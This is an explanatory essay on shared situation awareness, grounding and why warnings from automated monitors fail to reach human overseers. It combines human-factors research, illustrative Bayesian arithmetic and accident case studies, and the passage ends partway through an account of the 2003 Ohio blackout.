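# Shared situation awareness and the handoff from automated monitors to human overseers

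## Situation awareness, supervision and handoff: the basic ideas

Shared situation awareness is a term from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and with one another. It means that several people have the same correct understanding of the things they all need to know. This matters when an automated system monitors a process and a person has to step in if something goes wrong, because a warning helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to act on it.

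Suppose the cooling of a chemical storage tank begins to fail. A monitor, an automated system that watches a process and signals when something looks wrong, puts an alert on a screen. An alert, which control rooms call an alarm, is a signal meant to get a person's attention. A technician reads it, but the shift supervisor, who is in the next room with a different display open, does not see it. She is the overseer, the person who is responsible for the process and has the authority to intervene, and only she may order the tank emptied. The technician assumes she has seen the alert and goes to look at a pump.

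The detection and the alert both worked, but there was no escalation, meaning that no one passed the warning to someone with more authority or expertise. Without escalation there can be no handoff, which is the transfer of control or responsibility from a machine to a person or from one person to another. The technician and the supervisor also lacked common ground, which is what people know in common and know that they know in common. Even if the supervisor had seen the alert, the technician would not have known that she had.

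### Supervisory control

On an ordinary evening, an automatic controller cools the tank by reading its temperature and moving the valves. The supervisor sets the target temperature, watches, and steps in if the controller cannot maintain it. Engineers call this division of work between machine and person supervisory control.

Supervisory control differs from manual control in what the person needs to know and when. Someone who turns a valve by hand to control temperature has to know the temperature, because every turn depends on it. A supervisor can go for hours without using that reading, then need it immediately, along with an understanding of what the controller has been doing and why that has stopped working. A person who no longer follows a process closely enough to take over immediately is "out of the loop".

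In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude. The aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, use the crash as their standard example of a whole crew with poor situation awareness.

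An automated system sometimes has information that its operator lacks and does not pass it on. In *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, Salmon describes an automated-vehicle collision in which the automation had detected an obstacle in the road but did not inform the operator. He thinks the designers had not worked out what the operator would need to be told, and he does not count the failure to inform as a breakdown of the automation.

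### What there is to know, and who needs to know it

Mica Endsley, whose 1995 definition of situation awareness is among the most widely accepted, divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is going on, such as a drop in the flow of cooling water. Level 2 is understanding what that means, in this case that a pump has stopped and the tank is warming. Level 3 is anticipating what comes next, here that the contents will be too hot in twenty minutes. Each level depends on the one below, so if nobody looks at a reading, the understanding and the forecast suffer too.

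Situation awareness refers only to a state of knowledge. Endsley, quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, calls the process of reaching that state situation assessment. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, also separates awareness from decision and action. This separation is useful in practice because a supervisor may understand the tank perfectly and still decide badly, which requires a different remedy from a lack of knowledge.

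Situation awareness has many other definitions. Nofi (2000), in *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, notes that one researcher had found fifteen. The plainest he quotes comes from a pilot: "knowing what's going on so you can figure out what to do".

*Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes team situation awareness from shared situation awareness. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member knows what their own job requires. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which two or more members have the same picture of the things they all need to know.

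Team members therefore don't each have to know everything. Stout and colleagues give the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who operates the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works, but he should know when the radar scope is not giving the officer some crucial piece of flight information, so that he can supply it himself.

The technician at the tank needs to know which valve a colleague has closed for repair, but the supervisor does not. The supervisor needs to know whether another tank has room for the contents. Both need to know that the cooling has failed, how long they have, and who is dealing with it. If the supervisor has not heard about the cooling, team and shared awareness both suffer. If she knows about the cooling but wrongly believes that the other tank is empty, shared awareness is intact but team awareness is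 not, and the team is still heading for trouble.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

Asking people how well informed they feel mostly measures their confidence. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests their knowledge instead. The experimenter pauses a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays, asks participants what is happening, and then resumes the simulation. Researchers compare each answer with ground truth, meaning the situation as the person running the exercise knows it. They can also compare teammates' answers with each other. Researchers have used SAGAT in aviation, air traffic control, power plants and military exercises. It requires a process that can be paused and someone who knows the right answers.

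Saner and colleagues adopt from Jones and Endsley a list of five possible outcomes for a question put to two people. Both may be right, only the first may be right, only the second may be right, both may be wrong in different ways, or both may give the same wrong answer.

The last of these is the deceptive one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the technician did phone the supervisor and tell her what he believes. An experimenter then freezes the scene and asks them both five questions.

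| Question | Truth | Technician | Supervisor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tank is losing its cooling? | Tank 4 | Tank 4 | Tank 4 | Both right |
| Which pump has stopped? | Pump B | Pump A | Pump A | Same wrong answer |
| Is the standby pump running? | No | Yes | Yes | Same wrong answer |
| Has anyone called maintenance? | No | No | Yes | Only the technician right |
| How many minutes until the tank is too hot? | 20 | 40 | 90 | Different wrong answers |

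The supervisor and the technician agree on three of the five questions, but they are both right on only one. An observer who checked only whether their accounts matched would report 60% agreement and might feel reassured, although only 20% of the picture is both shared and correct. The supervisor sends a fitter to pump A. She has no reason to doubt the technician, because what she knows of the pumps came from him, and when she repeats it back to him it sounds like confirmation.

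When people have the same wrong understanding of a situation, Jones and Endsley call their awareness shared but inaccurate. Saner and colleagues are stricter and count awareness as shared only where it is also correct.

Their own experiment shows that the rule is hard to quantify. They followed 17 service members and defence contractors through a training exercise in rescuing captured, missing or isolated personnel. The trainees worked in Army, Navy and special operations groups, with a fourth, joint group meant to oversee the whole operation. The groups sat in separate places and could communicate by e-mail, chat, a shared bulletin board and fax. Senior staff gave news of each incident to only one group, and the trainees had to work out for themselves who else should be told. The researchers stopped each of the five scenarios three times and asked the same seven questions. These began with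 how many incidents the trainee knew of and went on to details of each one, such as who was coordinating the rescue, what condition the missing people were in and how great the threat was.

The opening question served as a check on the others, since a trainee who reported four incidents when there were three had one imaginary incident in mind. Saner and colleagues multiplied each person's average on the other questions by

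1 − |incidents reported − actual incidents| / actual incidents

which for that trainee comes to about 0.67. The correction brought the mean individual score down from 0.27 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect. At no stop did any trainee answer everything correctly.

To score a pair, they took the two people's scores on each question, p1 and p2, and computed

similarity = 1 − |p1 − p2| / (p1 + p2)

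and then averaged over the questions. The mean for pairs was 0.60 before correction and 0.40 after it. It looks odd that pairs should do better than individuals, and the formula is the reason. Two people who each score 0.2 on a question get a similarity of 1, as high as two people who know everything. If there are two incidents and each person is right about a different one, both score 0.5 and the similarity is again 1, although they have no correct answer in common. Saner and colleagues concede that their formula cannot separate agreement between two people from their shared agreement with the truth. The 0.40 is best read as a measure of how alike the scores were.

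The correction for miscounted incidents has a similar weakness. For a pair, Saner and colleagues square each person's proportional error, add the squares and take the square root. With three real incidents, the combined error is about 0.47 whether both people report four or one reports four and the other reports two. They meant to penalise errors that diverge more heavily than errors that coincide, but squaring removes the sign that would distinguish them.

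Saner and colleagues found that, over the whole exercise, pairs further from the joint group, its hub, had more similar scores. They had expected pairs close to the hub to share the most. In the early scenarios, though, distance went with lower scores, and only in the last did it clearly go with higher ones. They suggest that news came to circulate among the service groups without passing through the joint group. If so, putting someone such as an overseer at the centre of an organisation does not by itself ensure that they know what is going on. I would not rely heavily on this result, and I don't think designers should either, because all 136 pairs came from the same 17 people, who changed groups between scenarios.

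### Where awareness lies

The accounts so far treat awareness as something a person has. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) proposes instead that the awareness needed for the work is spread across a system of people and equipment, and that no single member has all of it. Salmon, one of the theory's developers, adds that people with different tasks will see the same information differently, so designers should aim for compatible pictures that together form a whole, rather than identical ones.

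In keeping with the theory, analysts record each transaction, meaning each time information passes between people or between people and equipment, without stopping the work to question anyone. From these records they build a network of the concepts in play, which shows who had access to what information at each moment. At the tank, the failing pump was recorded in the monitor's log and the technician knew about it, but no transaction passed this information to the supervisor.

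Endsley and proponents of distributed situation awareness disagree less than they appear to about whether team members must know the same things. In Endsley's definition of team awareness, each member needs to know different things, and shared awareness covers only the overlap. They disagree mainly about what to examine. Endsley's method tests what the supervisor knew, while the distributed method traces how the information should have reached the supervisor. An investigator of a failed handoff would want both, because a supervisor can receive a message and still misunderstand it.

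### "Loss of situation awareness" as a verdict

The sharpest objection is to using the term to explain accidents. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, argues that saying someone lost situation awareness means only that we now know more about the situation than that person did then. Once the outcome is known, anyone can find a critical fact that the operator did not know. Dekker also uses a demonstration by John Flach, an earlier critic, that the explanation is circular: the operator lost awareness because he was complacent, and we know he was complacent because he lost awareness.

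Dekker is concerned about the people who are said to have lost situation awareness. According to a count he cites, 85% of the reports that Australia's transport safety investigators produced in 1996 mentioned such a loss. He also describes a criminal case in which the prosecution argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. Used this way, he writes, the phrase stands for a breach of the duty of care.

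In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton agree with him about the blame but keep the concept of situation awareness, arguing that systems, rather than individuals, lose it. Their example is a level crossing near Kerang, in the Australian state of Victoria, where a truck hit a passenger train in June 2007 and eleven passengers died. The official investigation found no causal role for the train, the truck, the road or the warning devices, which left the driver. Prosecutors charged him, and a jury acquitted him. Salmon and colleagues looked at the wider system and found that the driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without ever meeting a train. Reports of earlier near misses had not been passed on through the system, the risk assessment had not raised enough concern for barriers to be installed sooner, and physical features at the site hid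 the train.

This is persuasive as a guide to where an inquiry should look, but weaker as a reply to the charge of circularity. Salmon and colleagues write that the system lost awareness because awareness is an emergent property, and that we know it is emergent because it does not reduce to individual cognition. That restates the theory without explaining the collision, which the near misses and the hidden train do explain.

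Endsley conceded neither point. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, also published in 2015, she concludes that the criticisms of her model rest on misreadings of it, and she compares the distributed account with existing models of individuals and teams. SA Technologies, the research firm with which she has long worked, lists another article she published that year in the same journal as Dekker's. Its title, *Situation awareness: Operationally necessary and scientifically grounded*, summarizes her position. Wickens agreed with her that the concept is useful.

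Freeze-and-ask experiments escape part of Dekker's objection. The experimenter fixes the questions and records the truth before anyone knows how the exercise will end, so a low score is not inferred from a bad outcome. Accident inquiries lack this protection because nobody stopped the process to ask questions. Even in the experiments, the choice of which facts to ask about can reflect hindsight from earlier accidents. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-science*, conclude that no one approach fits every problem and that investigators should match the model to the case.

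When a warning fails to reach the supervisor, logs and recordings can establish when the alert appeared, on whose screen, and whether anyone passed it on. Investigators have a harder time determining how she would have interpreted it, and this is where they can most easily slip into judging her by what they have learned since.

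## Why people assume that others already know

The technician at the tank kept quiet because he assumed the supervisor had seen the alert. People who work together leave a great deal unsaid, and they are usually right to, because nobody could get through a shift while checking that every colleague had read and understood every message. We still need to explain why the assumption lasts when it is false, even when the two people meet and talk.

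### How two people establish that something is known

Two people have common ground on a fact only if each also knows that the other knows it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call adding to common ground "grounding" and argue that it takes more than speaking. In a recorded conversation they analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until she understood it. A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases, in which one person presents something and the other gives evidence of having understood it.

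When Alan stops speaking, Barbara may not have noticed that he spoke, may have noticed without catching the words, may have caught the words without grasping what he meant, or may have understood him. A supervisor can be in the same four states with an alert. She may be away from the screen, see a line flashing, read that the flow to tank 4 is low, or understand that the tank will soon overheat. The technician, looking at his own screen, cannot tell which state she is in.

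How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. They aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. In a set of British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because a single wrong digit makes a number useless. Two people may also set the standard differently. A father teaching a five-year-old boy to work a machine may keep testing him long after the boy is satisfied that he understands.

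Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming it whenever they see no sign of misunderstanding. Speakers who relied on the absence of such signs would often accept things with little justification. The evidence may be an "uh huh", a reply that fits, or the listener's steady attention. Steady attention and fitting replies also prevent an infinite regress, in which every acknowledgement would need its own verbal acknowledgement and no conversation could end. A fitting reply shows understanding while moving the conversation forward.

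This kind of evidence is easy to get face to face and harder to get elsewhere. Two people in a room can see and hear each other and respond without delay. People using e-mail can't, though they can revise a message before sending it and reread it afterwards. The sender may never learn whether the message arrived, and has no guarantee that the recipient will read it promptly. Clark and Brennan hold that people try to minimise the joint effort of grounding, so they predict that people will use whatever techniques take the least effort in the medium they have. A shared alert screen resembles e-mail in that the technician has to stop what he is doing and go to ask the supervisor to find out whether she has seen the alert.

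*Reconsidering Common Ground* applied their model to a recorded fragment of abdominal surgery and had difficulty using it as a tool of analysis. That is a reason to be careful when extending the model from conversations to workplaces where people also communicate through instruments and what they do with their hands.

### Silence as confirmation

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extend the idea from conversation to teamwork. They list several ways in which teams lose common ground, among them inexperience of working together and access to different data, and they pick out confusion over who knows what as the one that needs most attention. They call it the fundamental common ground breakdown, and it runs as follows:

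1. A believes that B knows something.
2. B does not know it, and does not know that he is supposed to.
3. B therefore does not ask about it.
4. A takes the absence of a question as confirmation that B knows.

Their main example is a talk that Gary had given in Scotland and his colleague Dave agreed to repeat in Vienna. Gary asked his production associate, Veronica, to send Dave the presentation, and she did. The day before the trip, Gary found Dave worrying about how much he still had to prepare. Gary was surprised and asked whether Dave had received the file, and Dave said he had. They went through it slide by slide and only then discovered that Dave had never heard of the exercise materials. Gary had used "presentation" to mean everything he used in Scotland, but Veronica thought he meant the slides, and the handouts were in a separate text file.

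Dave could not have asked for the handouts, because he did not know they existed. His confirmation that he had received the file was true, but it made matters worse.

Klein and colleagues distinguish wrongly assuming that someone knows something from an ordinary lack of shared understanding. Once A is convinced that B knows, A interprets everything B says and does based on that belief and explains away whatever does not fit. The misunderstanding grows until something happens that A cannot explain, which they call a coordination surprise. They remark that people usually then wonder whether the other person is stupid or crazy.

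One explanation is that people reason wrongly about what Clark called the joint action ladder. A message succeeds when the recipient attends to it, perceives its contents, understands it and acts on it. Inferring the earlier steps from a later one is fairly safe, since a supervisor who responds to an alert by ordering a tank emptied has almost certainly read it. It is risky to infer a later step from an earlier one, because an alert can appear on her screen without her reading it, and she can read it without understanding it.

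In one air traffic control case, an airline dispatcher looking after about 30 aircraft saw thunderstorms ahead of a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. He agreed a new route with the captain and the first air traffic control centre, then turned to his other flights. The next centre to take over the aircraft rejected the new route and put the flight back on its original one. The captain accepted this because he assumed that the centre knew about the weather. But the centre had incomplete weather data for that area, and its controllers were concentrating on north–south traffic along Florida's east coast. The storms trapped the aircraft to the south, where it circled until fuel ran low, and then the crew flew through the front to reach Miami. The dispatcher could have explained the detour, but he did not know that the second centre had rejected it.

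Klein and colleagues doubt that it would have helped Gary much to have Veronica report back what she had understood. She would have mentioned the text file only if she had been unsure whether to send it, and in that case she would have asked. They think Gary would have done better to tell her the purpose, which was for Dave to run the same programme in Vienna that Gary had run in Scotland.

### What silence is worth

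Silence is sometimes good evidence. Klein and colleagues point out that a shared script gives meaning to inaction. If everyone who sees a problem is bound to react in a particular way, the lack of that reaction suggests that the problem is not there. A technician can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how strongly a colleague's silence should persuade him.

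Let p be the probability, before anyone has spoken, that the supervisor knows about the cooling. Let a be the probability that she would ask about it if she did not know. If she does know, assume for now that she says nothing. Silence can then come about in two ways. Either she knows, which has probability p, or she does not know and fails to ask, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − a). The probability that she knows, given that she is silent, is the first of these as a share of both:

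P(knows | silence) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Suppose that p is 0.7. The technician believes that an uninformed supervisor would ask nine times out of ten, so he sets a at 0.9. In fact she would ask one time in twenty, so the true value of a is 0.05. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 such occasions. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | What the technician assumes (a = 0.9) | What is true (a = 0.05) |
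|---|---|---|
| She knows and says nothing | 700 | 700 |
| She does not know and asks | 270 | 15 |
| She does not know and says nothing | 30 | 285 |
| Share of silences in which she knows | 700 / 730 = 96% | 700 / 985 = 71% |

Because of her silence, the technician has gone from 70% to 96% confident that someone in authority knows about the tank. His confidence should have risen by only about one point. He thinks there is a 4% chance that nobody in authority knows, but the real chance is 29%.

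The technician understandably overrates a, the chance that an uninformed supervisor would ask about the cooling, because he may be thinking only of whether she would ask once she suspected a problem. She must first suspect one. Suppose that a supervisor with a suspicion would ask nine times in ten, but that only one uninformed supervisor in eighteen would have any suspicion. Then a is 0.9 × 1/18, or 0.05. He may be right that she is conscientious and speaks up readily, and still be wrong about how strongly her silence suggests that she already knows.

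More silence does not correct the error, because silence in one half-hour is not independent of silence in the next. A supervisor with no reason to ask at two o'clock probably has none at three. If he wrongly treats three quiet half-hours as independent evidence, and thinks she would have asked in each with probability 0.5 if she did not know, his belief that she knows rises from 0.7 to about 0.95.

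The assumption that an informed supervisor would say nothing also deserves a second look. If she knew that the cooling had failed, she would probably mention it, or start making room in another tank. Let s be the probability that she would stay silent although she knew. The formula becomes

P(knows | silence) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone who knows stays silent with probability s = 0.3, and someone who doesn't know asks with probability a = 0.05. Her silence then lowers the probability that she knows from 0.7 to about 0.42, so the technician should doubt that she knows. This arithmetic supports Clark and Brennan's preference for positive evidence. If uninformed people rarely ask, it may be better for whoever has the information to send it unasked.

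### Why the first guess is too high

So far we have assumed that the technician's starting figure, p, is correct. Experiments on how well people judge what they have conveyed suggest that p will often be too high.

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences so as to convey one particular meaning. According to the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, 40 pairs took part, most of them undergraduates at the University of Chicago. Twelve sentences had an ambiguous structure, such as one in which Angela kills "the man with the gun" and either of them could have the gun. The other four contained an ambiguous word. After reading each sentence, the speaker turned away, so that the listener's face gave no clues, and judged whether the listener had understood. Speakers thought that listeners had understood 72% of the time,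 but the actual figure was 61%. Listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Schonwlad's piece for the university's news office, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that when speakers thought they had succeeded they were wrong in 46% of cases, and that they wrongly thought they had failed in only 12%. These numbers fit the other two (61% of sentences understood, 72% believed understood) almost exactly if speakers believed that 46% of the misunderstood sentences had got through and that 12% of the understood ones had not (0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 = 0.72). They do not fit if 46% is a share of the cases in which speakers felt understood. On the reading that fits, a speaker who felt understood was wrong about a quarter of the time, but speakers still failed to notice nearly half of all the misunderstandings.

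Knowing the intended meaning does not seem to be enough to make people overestimate how often listeners understand. Keysar and Henly told 37 other people what each sentence was supposed to convey, then played them recordings of the speakers. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the actual rate. Keysar attributes the difference between speakers and overhearers to the act of speaking, which takes mental effort and leaves speakers aware of every pause and stress they put in. The speakers overestimated even though the experimenters had told them that the sentences were ambiguous. Ordinary speakers get no such warning, so Keysar and Henly think that their experiment, though artificial, may understate the problem.

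Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, repeated the exercise with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers, who sat back to back. Each of the 12 phrases had four possible meanings, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers paid for accuracy. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, but speakers estimated 70% and listeners estimated 85%. In 61% of rounds both people believed they had succeeded, and in about half of those rounds they were wrong. Lau and colleagues then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. The Americans chose correctly 35% of the time but estimated 65%.

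In a handoff, the listeners' error matters as much as the speakers'. A supervisor who wrongly believes she has understood a message has no reason to ask questions, and if she says "OK", her sincere reply doesn't show the technician whether she understood.

Familiarity can make people more confident without making them more accurate. UChicago News' *Couples sometimes communicate no better than strangers, study finds* describes an experiment in which speakers were more confident that they had been understood by their spouses than by strangers, although the spouses did no better. A second experiment, with 60 students at Williams College, found the same pattern among friends. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, report a related effect in listeners. They played recordings in related and distant languages to 116 Italians and 296 Mandarin speakers, with a written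 translation of each sentence. Both groups overestimated their grasp of the speaker's intention more when the language was related to their own. Colleagues in neighbouring trades, who share some of their vocabulary, may make a similar mistake, though the people in these experiments were not working together.

All of these listeners had to guess without asking. Lau and colleagues say their results apply directly to one-way messages such as e-mails and voicemails, and more tentatively to conversation, where people can interrupt and correct each other. There is evidence that such correction works. In *Are people sensitive to problems in communication?* (2020), one person described shapes for a partner to identify over repeated rounds. Partners were less confident when communication had failed, and they tended to ask for clarification in rounds that were going badly.

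This limits the illusion but does not rule out the breakdown. The partner in that experiment knew that a shape was being discussed and could tell when a description made no sense, whereas the supervisor at the tank has received no description. If someone had started a conversation about the cooling, a might well be high, but nobody has, so it is low.

Lau and colleagues cite a 2010 study of hospital interns handing over their patients at a change of shift. The researchers asked the departing intern what the most important information about each patient was, and asked the incoming intern what he or she had understood it to be. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not name the same item. Both sides rated the handoff as high quality.

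Overestimates of p, the chance that the supervisor already knows, and a, the chance that she would speak up if she didn't, compound each other. If p is really 0.5 and a is really 0.05, her silence leaves the probability that she knows at about 0.51. The technician, who assumes p is 0.7 and a is 0.9, puts it at 0.96.

### Facts that only one person holds

A fact may also stay with one person even when nobody has formed a belief about what the others know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, examined how groups combine facts that their members hold separately. They asked university students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so anyone who saw all the information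 should have preferred A.

In one condition, with 72 students, Stasser and Titus gave every member all the information. In another, with 84, they divided it up. Each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different pair for each person. For B, each member saw all four good points and only one bad one. This gave every member reason to prefer B, although the group could still have rebuilt the complete profiles by talking. A third condition, also with 72 students, hid A's strengths in the same way but split the members' first preferences between B and C.

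The groups that had only partial information did not piece together the full profiles. They chose the candidate who had the most support among members at the start. Stasser and Titus tested members' recall before and after the discussion and found that talking tended to preserve their distorted views of the candidates.

Their explanation is partly statistical. Members mention only some of what they know, so a fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up. If, for illustration, each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability 0.3, independently of the others, then a fact known to only one member comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. People also recall and argue for whatever supports the candidate they already favour, which adds to the effect.

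This mechanism differs from the one that Klein and colleagues describe, because no member of the group has to believe that the others know about A's good points. A fact that one member holds has one chance to be mentioned, while a fact that four members hold has four. The result is the same for an overseer, since a meeting at which everyone speaks freely may still fail to bring out a reading that only one technician saw. A was the best candidate only in the sense that the group's combined information favored A. Unlike the choice in an election, whether a pump is failing has a correct answer, and colleagues can go and look once someone mentions it.

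### Three accidents

The crash of Avianca Flight 052 in January 1990 is the closest example of the breakdown Klein and colleagues describe. The Boeing 707 was bound for New York's Kennedy airport, and controllers had kept it circling for more than an hour because of bad weather and heavy traffic. The crew told one controller that they needed priority, could hold for only about five more minutes, and no longer had the fuel to reach Boston, their alternate airport. When that control centre arranged the handoff to the next, it mentioned the five-minute limit but not that the plane could no longer reach Boston. The later controllers treated the flight as an ordinary arrival. The plane missed its first approach, ran out of fuel while returning for another, and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people.

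The crew believed the controllers already knew the flight was in a bad condition, and one crew member assures the others of this on the cockpit recording. The controllers did not know and had no particular reason to ask. The crew had told one controller, then dealt with his successors as though they had heard it too.

Vague wording also contributed heavily to the accident. The crew asked for "priority", which did not oblige controllers to clear the way, and never declared an emergency on the radio. The captain told the first officer to declare one. The first officer instead told the controller that they would try the approach again and were running out of fuel, then assured the captain that he had passed the message on. It is hard to establish from a recording whether deference, language or strain softened his words. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air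 accidents, blamed the crew for managing their fuel badly and for failing to tell controllers of the emergency in time. It also criticised the lack of standard terms for low fuel.

Eastern 401 fits less well, because someone did ask. While the crew worked on the landing-gear light, an approach controller saw a radar reading of 900 feet for their aircraft, which should have been at 2,000. He asked the crew how things were coming along. They said they were okay and wanted to turn back towards the airport, and the aircraft hit the ground within a minute.

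His question could not reveal whether the crew knew their altitude. A crew preoccupied with a light bulb would assume he was asking about the light and give the same answer either way, so by Bayes' rule the answer should not have changed his estimate. Klein and colleagues describe a very similar exchange in a flight simulator. Researchers had programmed a leak into one wing tank, and the captain, who suspected a faulty gauge, asked the first officer whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. He was struggling to keep the aircraft level, but he was managing, and he assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. The first officer argued afterwards that the captain should have asked whether the aircraft was out of balance.

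The Miami controller, however, may not have assumed that the crew knew they were low. He told investigators that radar sometimes briefly showed a wrong altitude, so he doubted the reading. The breakdown also does not explain why nobody in the cockpit was watching the altimeter. The crew's absorption in the light explains this better than any belief about what a colleague knew, although each of them may also have supposed that another was flying the aircraft.

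The Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry, capsized just outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, in March 1987 because it had sailed with its bow doors open. Nearly 200 people died. The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was supposed to make sure they were closed, but he also had to be on the bridge for departure. He left the car deck believing that the assistant bosun was on his way. The master could not see the doors from the bridge.

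Under the company's standing orders, heads of department were to tell the master of anything they knew that made the ship unready, and if he heard nothing he was to assume it was ready. The formula for the silent supervisor applies here if p is now the probability that the ship is ready and a is the probability that someone reports when it is not. The rule is sound only if a is close to 1. But an officer can report only a fault he knows about, and the man best placed to know about this one was asleep. Control-room operators in Ohio made a similar inference from a quiet alarm system before the blackout of August 2003.

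The master was therefore wrong about the state of the ship, whereas Gary, in the Vienna case, was wrong about what a colleague knew. The chief officer's belief about the assistant bosun is closer to Gary's, but it concerned what a colleague would do. Neither the master's error nor the chief officer's belief explains the company's part. Masters in the fleet had asked for bridge lights that would show whether the doors were open or shut, and managers ashore had refused. Such a light would have given the master positive evidence, so he would not have had to rely on anyone being awake to report.

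## Warnings that reached someone other than the person in charge

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio power company's control room stopped working, and nobody told the operators. About two hours later, a blackout had spread across parts of eight American states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The company's computer engineers had known for most of that time that its servers were in trouble. Engineers at a neighbouring company had seen a shared power line fail and had telephoned to ask about it. The operators had the authority to cut off some customers to save the rest, but they were among the last to understand what was happening.

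Control rooms record their telephone calls, so investigators could determine who said what to whom, often to the minute. The account below comes mainly from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy ran the high-voltage lines around Cleveland and Akron. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the neighbouring system, and some lines connected the two. Each company had a reliability coordinator, an organisation that watches the grid across a wider region. FirstEnergy's was the Midwest ISO (MISO) and AEP's was PJM. When a line trips, meaning that protective equipment disconnects it, the remaining lines carry its power as well as their own.

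FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing a single alarm. New readings piled up behind that alarm until they overflowed the program's buffers. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct readings and sending them to AEP and MISO. Alarm systems can be set up to signal their own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not, so the operators had no reason to check their screens one at a time, which would still have shown them every reading.

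| Time | What happened | Who knew, and what they supposed |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Nobody. The operators take the quiet for a normal afternoon |
| 14:20 | Remote consoles begin to fail | An automatic page goes to a computer engineer |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | AEP sees it and telephones at 14:32. FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm and say they saw nothing |
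| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | Pages go to the computer staff, who do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips | Nobody notices. MISO finds it in a log that evening |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server | They believe they have fixed it. The alarms are still frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP telephones again about the 14:27 trip | FirstEnergy's operator has had no alarms and so sees no problem |
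| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips | A tree-trimming crew sees it happen, and 13 minutes later reports the wrong line |
| 15:36 | MISO warns FirstEnergy of the overload that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause | MISO does not know that the line has already gone |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for good | AEP and PJM are still discussing how to relieve it |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating | The computer staff learn for the first time that the alarms are dead |
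| 15:56 | PJM warns of an overload on the Sammis–Star line | FirstEnergy's operators think that AEP must have lost some lines |
| 16:05 | Sammis–Star trips | The failures begin to spread beyond Ohio |

The pages went to the people who repair servers, which is where any company would send them. The Task Force thought that the computer staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, but found no sign that they told the control room when they started work or when they finished. After the restart, their diagnostics showed every expected process running. The alarm process was running, but it was still stalled, as it had been when it moved to the backup server and brought that down too. A call to the control room to ask whether alarms were coming through might have exposed the fault at 15:08. Instead the operators carried on for another 34 minutes. (In one passage the Task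 Force has the computer staff reporting the dead alarms to the operators, but its own timeline and the recorded call have it the other way round.)

AEP's calls are harder to explain because they did reach the people in charge. FirstEnergy's operators checked AEP's reports against their own screens and concluded that AEP was mistaken or that the matter did not concern them. They discussed the first call among themselves at 14:51, with some unease, and then dropped it. They were honest in reporting no alarms, but their alarm system had failed, and their denials led AEP to doubt good evidence. A technician at the South Canton substation had confirmed the trip, but at 15:20, a minute after FirstEnergy again denied any trouble, AEP decided to treat what its fault recorder showed as a "fluke" and to look for a problem in its own equipment.

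The operators did not combine their own information either. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for transmission. Each kept a handwritten log that the others could not see, and the room had no wall map of the lines. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times in eleven minutes to report voltage swings. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but investigators could not determine whether he wrote it then or later, and they found no sign that he told anyone. Even the operator who told the computer staff at 15:42 that "we've got something seriously sick" does not appear to have told his colleagues then.

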